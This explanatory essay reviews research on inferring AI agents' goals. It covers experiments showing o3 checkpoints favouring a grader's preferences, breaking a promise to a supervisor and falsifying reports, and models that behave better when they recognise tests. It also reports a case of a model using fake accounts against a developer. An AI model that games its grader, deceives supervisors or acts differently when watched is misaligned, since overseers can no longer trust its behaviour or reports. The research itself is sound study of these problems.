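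An observer can sometimes run an agent repeatedly from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a traveller in an airport. Over many runs, scattered errors average out and whatever is systematic remains. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. An observer with only one long run cannot average out the scatter, and should probably use a lower β for a long task than for a short one.

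Error-incoherence is a proportion, so a better model can have a higher error-incoherence and still make fewer errors of both kinds. The researchers also chose tasks with a clear target, where they thought the training objective matched what the developers wanted. They worry that where the two do not match, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would reliably do the wrong thing.

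### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what the user wants, or whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader gives high scores for doing what the user wants, the two goals produce the same behaviour, just as A and B do while an actor climbs column 4.

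Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these goals by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

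```
gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it
      − how often it uses that style when the other party prefers it
```

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please the user.

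To check the method, the researchers first trained three models to please a known party: the grader, the user or the developer's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to its training, which started from a model that already favoured the grader.

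They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. On two of the four main tests, the growth was weaker and the evidence was mixed.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke it.

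| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

In both columns, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. These were intermediate versions of o3, so the figures don't apply to the one OpenAI released. The documents may have made honesty more prominent to the model whichever party they said valued it, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

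Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. On one coding feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 for a version that had learned to exploit its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

This method uses Newell's principle in almost its original form. The researchers change what the agent knows and infer its goal from the actions it then selects, without needing to know how much effort each action takes. Their results also suggest that an observer should include "win the grader's approval" among the candidate goals for an agent trained in this way. An observer who leaves it out will attribute the agent's good behaviour to a wish to serve the user.

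### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that wants a grader's approval has a reason to behave differently when it thinks it is being graded. Keyhole recognition assumes that being watched doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but recent models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

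An agent can notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, so noticing does not by itself make a test misleading. Evidence about how noticing affects behaviour is scarce. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested was connected to what it did, and linked the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An observer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct for it.

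Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes Anthropic's statement that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised many tests and "would generally behave unusually well" afterwards. A more recent dispute concerns an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the good behaviour in the test, but they predict different behaviour outside it.

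This matters even when an agent isn't deceptive, because it may simply do what it thinks the test requires. In examples published by Højmark and colleagues, some models treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a trap, and GPT-5.5 wrote code in the user's style because of this suspicion. An observer who took this at face value would have counted it as evidence that the model serves users. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. Because models can reason this way, the main experiment trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same technique could help measure other dispositions that models might hide or exaggerate during a test.

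### Language models as observers

People increasingly ask language models to interpret and predict what others do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well five models do this by asking them to predict 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. A correlation of 1 with expected value would mean that people always chose, or a model always predicted, the option worth more on average.

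| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o's predictions, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o's predictions, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it overestimated how often people take the better gamble, predicting that they nearly always would. More capable models generally overestimated this more. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were.

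The models did much better, judged by agreement with human observers, when they inferred preferences from choices. Liu and colleagues used 47 cases in which a person picks one of several sets of objects and an observer infers what that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. But people overestimate how rational others are, so the models reproduced the human assumption of rationality along with its errors. Agreement with human observers is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred somebody's preferences correctly.

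Later work offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict people's risky choices, then had GPT-4.1 label the psychological ideas in its reasoning. GPT-4.1 labelled expected value 6,495 times and prospect theory only 113 times. These counts show which ideas the model relied on, not how accurate it was, and people's choices do partly follow expected value. Priyadarshini, in *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, reports a study that found the same overestimate in strategic situations, where each person's best choice depends on what others do. In the game with the two locked doors, a model that made this mistake would expect a deliberately misleading step from someone who was simply walking to B.

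Language models now observe other AI agents too, and AISI describes it as typical for one frontier model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments fit the models' predictions poorly, but an AI agent might fit them better. A monitor that predicted the best choice every time would rarely be wrong about GPT-5.2 choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, but it would often be wrong about an agent halfway through an eight-step task whose costs had just changed. It might then mistake an outdated plan for evidence of a hidden goal.
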